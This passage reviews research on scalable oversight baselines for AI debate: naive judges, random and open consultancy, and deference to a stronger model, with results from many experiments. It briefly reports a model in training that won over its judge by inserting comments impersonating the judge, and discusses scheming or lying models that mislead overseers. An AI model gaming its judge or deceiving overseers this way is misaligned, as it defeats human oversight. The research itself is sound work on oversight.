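Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judges were better prepared to answer questions directly than to judge debates. Users mostly ask models questions, and developers choose training methods partly by how well models do on question-answering benchmarks. A transcript of two models contradicting each other is less familiar to the judges. If this explanation is right, training gave the naive judge an advantage, and fine-tuning the judges on debates might remove it.

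Some of the transcripts fit this explanation. The team studied 12 debates on logic problems that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. But a judge that was simply bad at logic would have made the same mistakes. Even if the explanation is right, it supports only the claim that debate might work with better judges. A developer using the 2024 judges would still have gained little or nothing from debate.

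Arnesen and colleagues trained a judge for debates later that year. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk that covers this work, reports that an earlier model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. With the trained judge, accuracy still rose as the debaters became stronger. However, the experiment again hid the story from the judge, so it doesn't show whether training would help a judge who sees everything.

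The 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues is more encouraging, because the team hid no information and never trained the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win over the judge with wrong answers, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell as training continued. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. The team considers this stability more important than the 2-point gain at the peak, since a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training. Debate may therefore help even when the judge has no special training, though the baseline here was training without a critic, not a judge working alone.

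In 2026, Carro and colleagues also used the judge's unaided answer as the baseline, and likewise hid no information from the judge. Each participant answered before and after the debate, and the first answer served as the naive-judge score. Both scores come from the same questions, whereas Khan and colleagues had to compare human scores from two separate batches of questions.

Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but the starting point was unusually low. Guessing would have given 50%, and the experimenters had arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false general belief about the topic. A participant who lost confidence in a false belief and then guessed would also have improved, so about half of the 16-point gain could in principle have occurred without anyone learning which answer was right.

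The results for model judges were as mixed as in 2024. When the experimenters didn't prompt the models to hold a particular belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Elasky and colleagues, using a one-sided adviser as their baseline, also found gains for some pairs of models and none for others.

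### When there is no expert judge

Experimenters can include an expert judge only when they can remove the judge's disadvantage, for example by supplying a missing story. They can't give a weak model the reasoning ability of a strong one. On tasks with no hidden information, the naive and expert conditions are the same. Kenton and colleagues could therefore run the expert condition on only three of their nine tasks.

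Researchers then need another ceiling. They can use a perfect score, the stronger model's own accuracy, or the result of training on correct answers, as Kenton and colleagues did in 2026. Each choice gives a different value for the performance gap recovered, so two studies that both report 60% may have quite different results.

Measuring any of these ceilings requires an answer key. Burns and colleagues point out that nobody will have one for superhuman work that people can't evaluate. Kenton and colleagues give more immediate examples of tasks without one, such as open-ended research, summaries of very long documents and trade-offs between values. Developers need oversight most on tasks like these, but they would have to rely on scores from questions that somebody could already answer.

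## An adviser told at random which answer to defend

In 2023, Michael and colleagues ran random consultancies, in which a single adviser, called the consultant, answered a judge's questions about a story the judge couldn't read.

1. The judge reads a question with one right and one wrong answer, and gives a probability for each.
2. The experimenters assign the consultant one of the answers, with a 50% chance of each. The judge doesn't know whether it is the right one.
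3. The consultant, who has read the story, argues for the assigned answer and can support it with verified quotations.
4. The judge responds with questions or doubts and an updated probability, then either asks for another round or ends the session.

The consultant can write up to 1,500 characters a round, including 500 of quotations, the same as two debaters get combined. The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stops at once with 50% on each answer scores −1.

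Michael and colleagues designed this baseline as a worst case of RLHF, in which the raters can't tell true answers from false ones and the model learns to argue well for something false. They instructed the consultant to behave like such a model on half the questions, instead of waiting for training to produce one. They acknowledge that this is harsher than ordinary RLHF, where the model may be right more than half the time and isn't trying to mislead anyone.

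Suppose the judge believes a share *t* of the consultants who defend the right answer and a share *f* of those who defend the wrong one. If consultants are equally likely to be assigned either answer, the judge's accuracy is ½*t* + ½(1 − *f*), which equals ½ + ½(*t* − *f*). A judge who believes every consultant, or none, scores 50%. Accuracy rises above 50% only if the judge believes honest consultants more often than dishonest ones. Human ratings would push a model towards the truth under roughly the same condition.

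Under the formula, better consultants can also make the baseline easier to beat, because accuracy falls if greater skill raises *f* more than *t*. Recchia and colleagues point to this pattern in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

### The 2023 experiment

Michael and colleagues compared debate with random consultancy twice, using human judges both times. The advisers were people in one comparison and GPT-4 in the other. Most of the 19 participants had experience in competitive debating, and 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The researchers wanted skilled human debaters to stand in for future AI systems.

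| Advisers | Judge accuracy after debate | Judge accuracy after random consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

With human advisers, debate had a 10-point advantage (p = 0.04). That is a fairly weak result, since the p-value would have risen above the usual 0.05 threshold if a few verdicts had been different. With GPT-4, the experiment detected no difference between the two protocols.

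The contrast is probably due to people being much better than GPT-4 at defending wrong answers. Judges were right in 60% of sessions where a human consultant had to defend the wrong answer. The overall figure of 74% for human consultants then implies that judges were right in about 88% of sessions with honest ones. With GPT-4, judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could spot GPT-4's clumsy lies but, when they caught none, could never be sure that it was honest.

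GPT-4 may have lied poorly partly because it was trained to be honest, and it is a poor guide to newer models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers four studies with 7,218 participants, and its human persuaders included elite debaters and professional canvassers. The human consultants of 2023 are now probably a better guide than GPT-4 to what a capable AI system could do, although persuading someone about an issue is different from hiding the key passage of a story.

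Human debate had an advantage even though it showed judges less evidence. Debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for consultancies, and ended after 2.7 rounds instead of 4.0. Which evidence the judge saw mattered more than how much. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

The conditions also started at different times. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July. The group of participants changed over those months, and the researchers could only partly control for this.

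### The dispute over equal odds

Critics object to random consultancy with an argument that has two premises:

1. Half the time, the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer, while the judge of a debate always hears both cases.
2. No developer would get answers this way.
3. So beating random consultancy shows mainly that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

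Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also argue that the finding is worthwhile but only a "sufficing" result, which doesn't help researchers find the best protocol. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate beat random consultancy on every task, but they concede that this baseline is probably weak because the consultant is as likely to be assigned the wrong answer as the right one.

In a comment on Roger's post *Open consultancy*, one of the researchers behind the debate experiments defended the equal odds, mainly as a way to make the final accuracies comparable. If a consultant is right 90% of the time, the judge can score 90% by always agreeing, without supervising anything. The debaters in these experiments take opposite sides, so the judge has no single adviser to defer to. Comparing the consultancy score with the debate score would therefore confuse the value of the supervision with the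 reliability of the adviser.

Equal odds also make an effect easier to detect. A judge who starts at 50/50 lacks one bit of information about the answer, while a judge who knows that the adviser is right 90% of the time lacks only 0.47 bits, so any protocol can give the second judge less than half as much information. The commenter added that researchers would have to correct for different starting points, which might also make it harder for human judges to stay well calibrated. In reply, Roger accepted random consultancy only as a "debugging baseline".

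The experiment's design makes the premise about hearing the wrong side true, and the effect on the score is large. If the human consultants of 2023 had defended the right answer in a share *q* of sessions, and judges had responded as they did, accuracy would have been 0.60 + 0.28*q*, matching debate's 84% once *q* reached about 86%. This is a rough estimate because judges would trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right, and its remaining wrong answers might be on harder questions.

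Still, hearing both sides doesn't guarantee a better verdict. GPT-4's debates did no better than its consultancies, so debate beating random consultancy is a real but modest finding.

The premise about deployment is also true, but only because a coin flip decides which answer the adviser defends. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that reviewing a single model's answer is already a form of consultancy. The commenter suggested that developers might also concentrate their checks on cases where a model tends to go wrong, which would bring the odds of a correct answer back towards 50/50. Random consultancy would then be a more relevant comparison, though a model that is honestly mistaken behaves differently from one instructed to mislead.

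Akbir Khan, lead author on the 2024 debate study with GPT-4-Turbo, gave a different defence in the same discussion. On some questions, the wrong answer may be easier to argue for than the right one. A scheming adviser that can choose its side will mislead the judge on every such question, whereas random assignment stops it from always picking the wrong side. Roger had already answered in the post that someone who knew a judge couldn't recognise good arguments on a question should flip a coin instead of consulting an AI. Khan's argument shows that letting the adviser choose can be worse, but it doesn't make random consultancy something a developer would use.

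The objection therefore applies to claims about deployment but not to diagnostic ones. Even as a diagnostic baseline, random consultancy doesn't isolate the effect of any one part of a debate, because the judge loses the evidence for the other answer, the chance to compare the two cases, and the rebuttals all at once.

### Adding the missing parts back

Arnesen and colleagues separated these parts in 2024 by testing two protocols that lie between random consultancy, which they call single consultancy, and debate.

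Ensembled consultancy runs two separate consultancies on each question, one for each answer, and averages the judge's probabilities. This corrects for a judge who is too trusting. Suppose a judge puts 80% on A after hearing the case for A, and 70% on B after hearing the case for B. The judge sided with the consultant both times. But 70% on B means 30% on A, so the average for A is 55% and the combined verdict is A. Averaging cancels out the judge's general tendency to agree and leaves the difference in strength between the two cases.

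In double consultancy, the judge sees both cases together and can compare them. Debate also allows rebuttal, because each debater reads the opponent's opening speech before writing their own second speech.

The team trained versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to act as advisers and persuade the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. Before any of this training, GPT-4-Turbo had agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, which would have made single consultancy easy to beat. So the team fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts until its probabilities were better calibrated. They tested the protocols on 433 questions and averaged the results over several stages of the advisers' training.

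| Protocol | What it adds | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One case, for a random answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A separate verdict on the other case, which corrects calibration | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Direct comparison of the two cases | 75% |
| Debate | Rebuttal, and training against an opponent | 77% |

Debate beat single consultancy, the usual baseline, by 9 points, but double consultancy beat it by 7 without any exchange between the advisers. Debate's gain over double consultancy, the strongest of the three baselines, was therefore 2 points.

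Rebuttal probably doesn't explain even those 2 points. Arnesen and colleagues also trained models for debates in which each side gives one speech and can't reply to the other. Judges were as accurate after these debates as after the two-speech version, so either the debaters' rebuttals were poor or the judge didn't use them. An 8-billion-parameter model may be bad at refuting arguments, and stronger debaters could give a different result. But Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues, who used much larger models, also found that extra rounds didn't help.

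The difference more likely comes from training. With one speech each, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, and only the advisers' training differs. The debaters learned from verdicts the judge gave after seeing both cases, while the consultants learned from verdicts on their own case alone. The judge's accuracy started out level under the two protocols, but in the second half of training it was significantly higher with the debaters at every stage except the last.

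Without an opponent, the consultants seem to have learned to persuade the judge without informing it. The final debate model quoted 96% more words from the story than the starting version did. The final consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this drop was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. The consultants' methods also transferred poorly to a different judge. When the team replaced the judge with an untrained GPT-4o, the debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, and the consultants' at 0.51.

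During training, judge accuracy rose by 4 points for debate and showed no clear trend for any form of consultancy. This is a better argument for debate than the 2-point gap, because debate's supporters want a method that keeps working as models improve. However, the team trained the consultants only for single consultancy, not double consultancy. A fairer comparison would use a pair of consultants that learn from the judge's verdict on both cases, although with one speech each that would be the same as debate.

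Debate's small average gain also came mostly from hard questions. Arnesen and colleagues called a question easy if an early debate model picked the right side when allowed to choose, as it did 66% of the time. Debate scored 82.5% to double consultancy's 82.2% on easy questions, and 65.7% to 62.0% on hard ones. Oversight matters most when the model would choose the wrong answer, so the average may understate debate's value. The lead on hard questions is still small, at 3.7 points on about 150 questions.

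### People who already hold a view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested random consultancy on judges who already had opinions about the topic, unlike judges of debates about unfamiliar stories. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge whether specific claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to reference sources. Participants answered both before and after the session, and their first answers provide a second baseline.

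| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after random consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate scored 10 points higher than consultancy, the same gap that Michael et al. and Khan et al. found with human judges. Compared with the judges' own first answers, the gain was 6.9 points. The choice of baseline matters most for the mainstream group, where debate scored 15 points higher than consultancy. About half of that gap arose because the consultants made these judges worse. Among sceptics, the gap was under 5 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

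Most of the harm came from consultants who argued against a judge's correct first answer. Mainstream judges kept the right answer in only 39.5% of these sessions. Across both groups, judges were right about 84% of the time after hearing a correct consultant and 37% after an incorrect one. By the same calculation as before, random consultancy would have matched debate if the consultant had been right about 70% of the time. This threshold is lower than the 86% in the 2023 experiment, so the result supports debate over a badly unreliable adviser more than over a typical one.

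In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised human accuracy by 16 points, while random consultancy lowered it from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop small enough to be chance. The 19-point difference between these changes may overstate debate's advantage, because the debate group started 10 points lower and had more room to improve. The final scores differ by only 9 points, which could easily be chance with about 100 people per condition. Consultancy raised people's confidence without making them more accurate.

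With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate didn't beat random consultancy. When the model wasn't prompted with a belief, its accuracy fell from 84% to 77% after consultancy and by 6 points after debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and Sonnet 4 had probably learned most of the relevant facts in training.

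## Accepting the stronger model's answer unchecked

A judge who always accepts the model's answer is right exactly when the model is right, so this baseline's score equals the model's accuracy on the test questions. Researchers can calculate it without running any sessions with judges.

A judge who checks the model's answers is more accurate than one who accepts them all only if checking corrects more errors than it introduces. Suppose the model gets a share *e* of the questions wrong, and the judge corrects a share *c* of those errors but rejects a share *h* of the model's right answers. The judge's accuracy is then (1 − *e*)(1 − *h*) + *ec*, compared with 1 − *e* for accepting every answer. Checking improves accuracy if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*h*, or equivalently if *c*/*h* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*.

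If the model is wrong half the time, the judge can beat deference just by rejecting wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. If the model is wrong 25% of the time, the judge has to reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate it rejects right ones. That ratio must exceed 9 at an error rate of 10%, and 99 at 1%. Even a perfect judge can't beat deference by more than the model's error rate, so a test on questions the model usually gets right leaves little room for any protocol to improve on deference.

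### Four questions, three right answers

Recchia and colleagues built an experiment around this comparison. In their first study, they gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They chose each person's questions so that the model had already answered exactly three of the four correctly.

Participants first gave a probability for each answer on their own, then chatted with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and gave a revised probability. The instructions said the assistant was right most of the time but not always, and suggested ways to catch mistakes, such as resetting the conversation and asking again. Participants couldn't look anything up elsewhere.

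People scored 55% alone and 71% with the model's help, while the model alone scored 75%. The assisted score is 16 points higher than people achieved alone, but 4 points lower than they would have achieved by accepting the model's answers unchecked (p = 0.007). Before the study, the researchers had predicted that people with the model's help would outperform the model alone.

Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) answered it correctly. The participants' overall score implies that they got about 82% of the other 576 questions right, so they missed about 100 that the model had answered correctly. They would have needed to get 87.5% of those 576 right to match the score from always accepting the model's answer.

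Only some of the 72 corrections came from checking. In 20 cases, the model argued for the right answer during the chat, although it had chosen the wrong one when the researchers first asked. Four participants seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, and six had learned nothing useful. In 40 cases, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that lies consistently.

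Before chatting, half the participants read two arguments from a model, one for each answer. This group scored 73% and the other group 69%, and the planned tests found no significant benefit. But on the questions the model had got wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001), with no matching loss found on the other questions. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result needs replication. Still, oversight is meant to produce this kind of improvement, which is hard to see in the overall score because the model got only a quarter of the questions wrong.

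### Twenty minutes of research per answer

Participants in the first study spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and internet access in their main experiment. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of points that GPT-4 suggested researching to check its answer.

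People with the list scored 73% and people without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). The participants did roughly 1,700 hours of research, at 20 minutes a question, and both groups were about as accurate as, but no better than, someone who had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%, but their individual scores varied much more. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have helped weaker participants and held back stronger ones, though ten people are too few to be sure, and the experimenters didn't assign them to this group at random.

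Researching a question also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Many participants treated not finding a contradiction as a sign that the AI was right. Confidence in wrong answers rose even among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

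The experiment tested one rather weak form of help. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested research points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The researchers had also planned the sample to detect an improvement of about 8 points, so they could have missed a smaller one. They write that their results provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

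### When people with a model beat the model

Bowman and colleagues had found the opposite in 2022. Their participants chatted with an Anthropic assistant while answering four-choice questions from two tests. MMLU is a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. QuALITY tests comprehension of a story, and participants had at most five minutes per question, too little time to read the whole story.

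| Who answers | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

On both tests, people working with the model beat its unchecked answers by about 18 points when the model answered directly, and by about 10 points when it reasoned first. This is a much stronger result than a gain over people working alone.

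The experiment was small, with four participants per test answering 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues had dropped a fifth participant from each test for outscoring the model without its help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which could have taught them when to trust the model. People overseeing a model on questions that nobody can grade wouldn't have that feedback. The feedback probably made little difference here, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

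Bowman and colleagues suggested that people did well by questioning the model carefully. To test this, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent none. Longer conversations were also associated with wrong answers in a replication with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain came from people simply answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

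A rough calculation shows that people could score about as high as Bowman and colleagues found without evaluating the model's arguments. If people guess among four options whenever they don't know the answer, an unaided score of 57.2% implies that they know about 43% of the answers. If they instead accept the model's answer on the other 57% of questions, and it is right on 57.2% of those, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, almost exactly the reported score. The calculation is generous, because people can't always tell which answers they know, and questions that are hard for people are probably harder for the model too.

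The transcripts are inconclusive, since hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes whatever strategy people used. The reanalysis also found no link between length and accuracy on QuALITY, where people couldn't have known the answers beforehand. On that test, participants often asked the model for a quotation and checked it against the story. The QuALITY result is therefore better evidence that people can check a model's work, at least when they have a text to check it against.

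If the strategy does explain the MMLU result, the gain should shrink as models improve, because it depends on people knowing things that the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues chose questions whose answers their participants were unlikely to know, which may be why the gain disappeared in their first study.

### Teams of people and AI in 106 experiments

Many fields outside AI safety have run similar comparisons. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The review measures differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

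| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Teams against people alone | +0.64 |
| Teams against the better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, AI help improved people's performance, but human-AI teams did worse than the better of their two members working alone. When the AI was the better member, this second baseline is the same as accepting the AI's answers unchecked. In those cases, teams did better than people alone by 0.74 and worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

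Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from one study, which used the same interface and equally accurate AI for both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. If so, oversight will be hardest when the model is more capable than its judge, the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

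Comparing teams only with people alone may also be misleading because of publication bias. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of it in that comparison but not in the stricter one, so the +0.64 may be too high.

These experiments are a limited guide to current models. Most predate widespread use of chat assistants, and about 85% of the measured effects come from tasks where people chose between fixed options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, teams slightly outperformed their better member working alone (+0.19), though this could be chance.

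The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the review and found only 10 in which participants were told the correct answers as they worked. Where the AI explained its output, teams with this feedback did better than the human or the AI alone, whichever was stronger (+0.30), and teams without it did worse (−0.31). The uncertainty range for the positive figure includes zero, and no experiment varied only the feedback. Feedback also requires someone who knows the answers, so overseers of superhuman work could get it only on practice questions.

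### Deferring to the better of two models

Deference can also change how we interpret a new protocol. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative to debate in which two strong models with different answers try to find the source of their disagreement. Either model may change its answer, and a weaker model then gives the verdict. The questions were expert-level, and exactly one of the two models had answered each one correctly.

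The judge scored 62.1% with this protocol, compared with 49.2% after debates and 19.6% alone. The paper's main claim is the 13-point gain over debate. But a developer who ignored the discussion and accepted the stronger model's first answer would have scored 64.6%. The protocol beat this baseline for one pair of models (67.6% to 64.9%) and did worse than it for the other (56.5% to 64.4%). Using this baseline requires knowing which model is stronger, but a developer could usually find that out from other tests.

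The protocol itself works largely through deference. The two models nearly always ended up agreeing, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest, and acknowledge that the protocol would be as vulnerable as debate if one were dishonest.

### Whether deference counts as oversight

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that this baseline amounts to no oversight, because it accepts every wrong answer, whether the model is mistaken or lying. In their own test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to argue for on school mathematics problems and picked the right one more than 90% of the time. Accepting its answers unchecked would therefore have scored well on accuracy, but it gets zero under the score they prefer.

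A judge who approves every answer during training rewards true and false answers equally. And a test on honest answers can't show how deference would perform with a model that lies when the stakes are high. A protocol could therefore do worse than deference on today's questions and still be worth developing.

However, the objection doesn't apply to the claim that a protocol gets more accurate answers from today's models. A developer who wants accurate answers now can simply accept the stronger model's answers, so the protocol has to be more accurate than that. Someone who claims instead that a protocol protects against bad answers should show how often it catches them.

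The first study by Recchia and colleagues shows how much this comparison depends on the model's error rate. Participants corrected 37.5% of the model's errors and missed about 18% of the questions the model had got right. If those two rates stayed the same as the model's error rate changed, the scores would be as follows.

| Share of questions the model gets wrong | Deference | People checking |
|---|---|---|
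| 5% | 95% | 80% |
| 25% (the actual study) | 75% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

Checking the model's answers would work better than accepting them unchecked once the model got about a third of the questions wrong. In practice, the rates behind this estimate would change. People would probably trust a model more if they knew it was right 95% of the time, and a deceptive model's errors might be harder to catch than honest mistakes.

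### Accuracy on the model's errors

Overall accuracy can't show whether a judge is overseeing the model or merely agreeing with it. If the model is right on 75% of questions, a judge who always accepts its answer will be right on all of those and wrong on the rest. A judge using another protocol might be right on 75% of each group. Both judges are 75% accurate overall, but if the model began to give more wrong answers, only the second would catch any of them.

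Researchers should report the judge's accuracy separately for questions the stronger model got right and questions it got wrong. They need both figures because, in a two-choice test, a judge who rejected every answer would score 100% on the model's errors. Readers can also use the two figures to work out how the protocol would compare with accepting every answer if the model's error rate were different.

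The two figures also matter when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If the participants in the first study had been approving or rejecting pieces of work, they would have stopped 72 bad pieces and turned down about 100 good ones. Ignoring the time and effort spent on it, checking would then have been worthwhile if approving a bad piece was more than about 1.4 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions, where keeping people involved can make sense even if the AI is more accurate on average, as long as they prevent rare but very harmful errors.

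Measuring accuracy on the questions a model gets wrong becomes harder as models improve. A model that is wrong on 5% of 200 questions leaves only ten errors to study. Researchers can add questions that the model gets wrong, as long as they adjust for them when calculating overall accuracy.

### When developers defer

Developers can check only some of a model's answers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this approach at Google DeepMind on the task of deciding whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times, and the team used the share of judgments that agreed as a measure of its confidence. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people.

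Over the whole set, the AI scored 87.7%, and a majority vote among several people scored 80.6%. On the 280 uncertain sentences, however, people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Using people's answers on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people could also see the evidence the AI had found. This second method scored 3.6 points higher than accepting every AI answer, while still accepting the AI's answer on 85% of the sentences. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which may slightly inflate the result, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

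The team also compared ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences, and reported accuracy separately for sentences the AI had judged correctly and incorrectly. Showing only the evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and didn't reduce it where the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the fuller help would have seemed to do nothing if the team had reported only overall accuracy. In a later round, when participants had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the version with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate overall.

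Full deference is reasonable when tests on similar questions show a low error rate, mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse, and no available reviewer can do better than the model. It can also happen without anyone choosing it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a reviewer given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could remove the benefit of having a person involved.

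Accepting the stronger model's answer only when it is confident doesn't protect against deception, because a model that lies may do so confidently. Jain and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't fully trust the verdicts of AI systems capable of scheming unless people have better ways to monitor those systems. A developer who shares that concern would also need people to check some of the confident answers.

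## An adviser that chooses which answer to defend

When someone asks a model a question, reads its explanation and decides whether to believe it, the model has chosen which answer to defend. This setup is called open consultancy, and the previous section covered some examples. Recchia and colleagues describe their experiments as open consultancy, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) consider the protocol used by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 similar.

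These were all prompted versions of open consultancy. The experimenters took an existing model, let it defend the answer it believed, and asked the judge for a verdict. Roger's original proposal, in *Open consultancy*, was a training method:

1. The model picks one of two answers to a question.
2. It writes a justification for that answer.
3. The judge reads the justification and says how likely the answer is to be right.
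4. The model receives that probability as its reward.

Random consultancy can use the same training, except that a coin flip decides which answer the model defends. After training, random consultancy still uses the judge's verdict. In the trained version of open consultancy, developers ask the model a new question and take its choice as the answer, so they need the judge only during training.

Developers accept the model's choice of answer under both deference and open consultancy, but only open consultancy trains the model in a way that might make its answers worth accepting.

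### The resemblance to ordinary training

Roger points out that this setup is almost the same as RLHF, where a model can write any answer and a reward model trained on human ratings scores it. If the question calls for a justification, a high score mostly means that the answer was convincing to the reward model.

Roger gives two differences. Reward models score other qualities besides how convincing an answer is, and they may have learned the right answers to many questions in training, so they can reward correct answers from memory. That wouldn't work for questions people can't answer, which are the ones scalable oversight is for.

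Trained open consultancy is therefore the consultancy baseline closest to what developers do, and a natural deployment baseline for debate as a training method. The prompted version is closer to how people use a finished model. Open consultancy never forces the consultant to argue for a falsehood, as random consultancy can, and Elasky and colleagues chose it as their main baseline for that reason.

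### Why a dishonest model might choose the truth

A scheming model, meaning one that secretly works against its operators, might choose to defend a wrong answer. Roger argues that training discourages this because it rewards the model for being convincing. If the best argument for the right answer is more convincing than the best argument for the wrong one, the model gets more reward by choosing the right answer, whatever it would prefer people to believe.

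For example, suppose a gullible judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 after hearing the best case for it, and gives the wrong answer 0.7 after hearing the best case for that. In random consultancy, this judge believes every consultant and is right 50% of the time. But a consultant that can choose its side earns more for defending the right answer, so it learns to choose that one. The judge only has to find right answers more convincing than wrong ones, and doesn't need to know how convincing a right answer should be.

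If the two numbers are reversed, the consultant learns to choose the wrong answer every time. This is why Akbir Khan defended random assignment. The argument for open consultancy therefore depends on truth having the advantage much more often than falsehood does.

The judge also has to ignore that the consultant chose its side. A judge who learned that the consultant was nearly always right would give it the highest score whichever answer it defended, and true answers would no longer earn more reward than false ones. Roger therefore suggests training the judge on consultants with randomly assigned sides, which gives random consultancy a practical use even if no one would get answers from it directly.

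### When the judge is noisy

*Open consultancy* also argues that the method can beat debate. In its first example, right answers are slightly easier to argue for than wrong ones, but the judge's reactions vary a lot from one argument to the next, and the model can't predict them.

Suppose, for illustration, that the judge gives a mean probability of 0.52 to right answers and 0.50 to wrong ones, and that each rating varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.10. In a debate, the judge picks the side with the higher rating. The 2-point advantage is small compared with the noise, so the judge picks the right answer only 56% of the time.

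A consultant in training learns from many ratings. The average of 1,000 ratings has a typical error of only about 0.3 points, which is small enough to show that right answers earn more. Since the consultant can't predict which wrong answers will be rated highly by chance, it does best by always choosing the right answer.

| Protocol | Share of final answers that are right |
|---|---|
| Random consultancy, judge decides | 54% |
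| Debate, judge decides | 56% |
| Open consultancy, judge decides | 58% |
| Open consultancy, model's choice is final | 100% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from no longer asking the noisy judge for the final answer, and debate can get the same benefit. Roger suggests "distilled debate", in which a model predicts who would win a debate and developers use the prediction as the answer. In this example, the right answer wins slightly more than half the time, so a good predictor would choose it every time and also score 100%.

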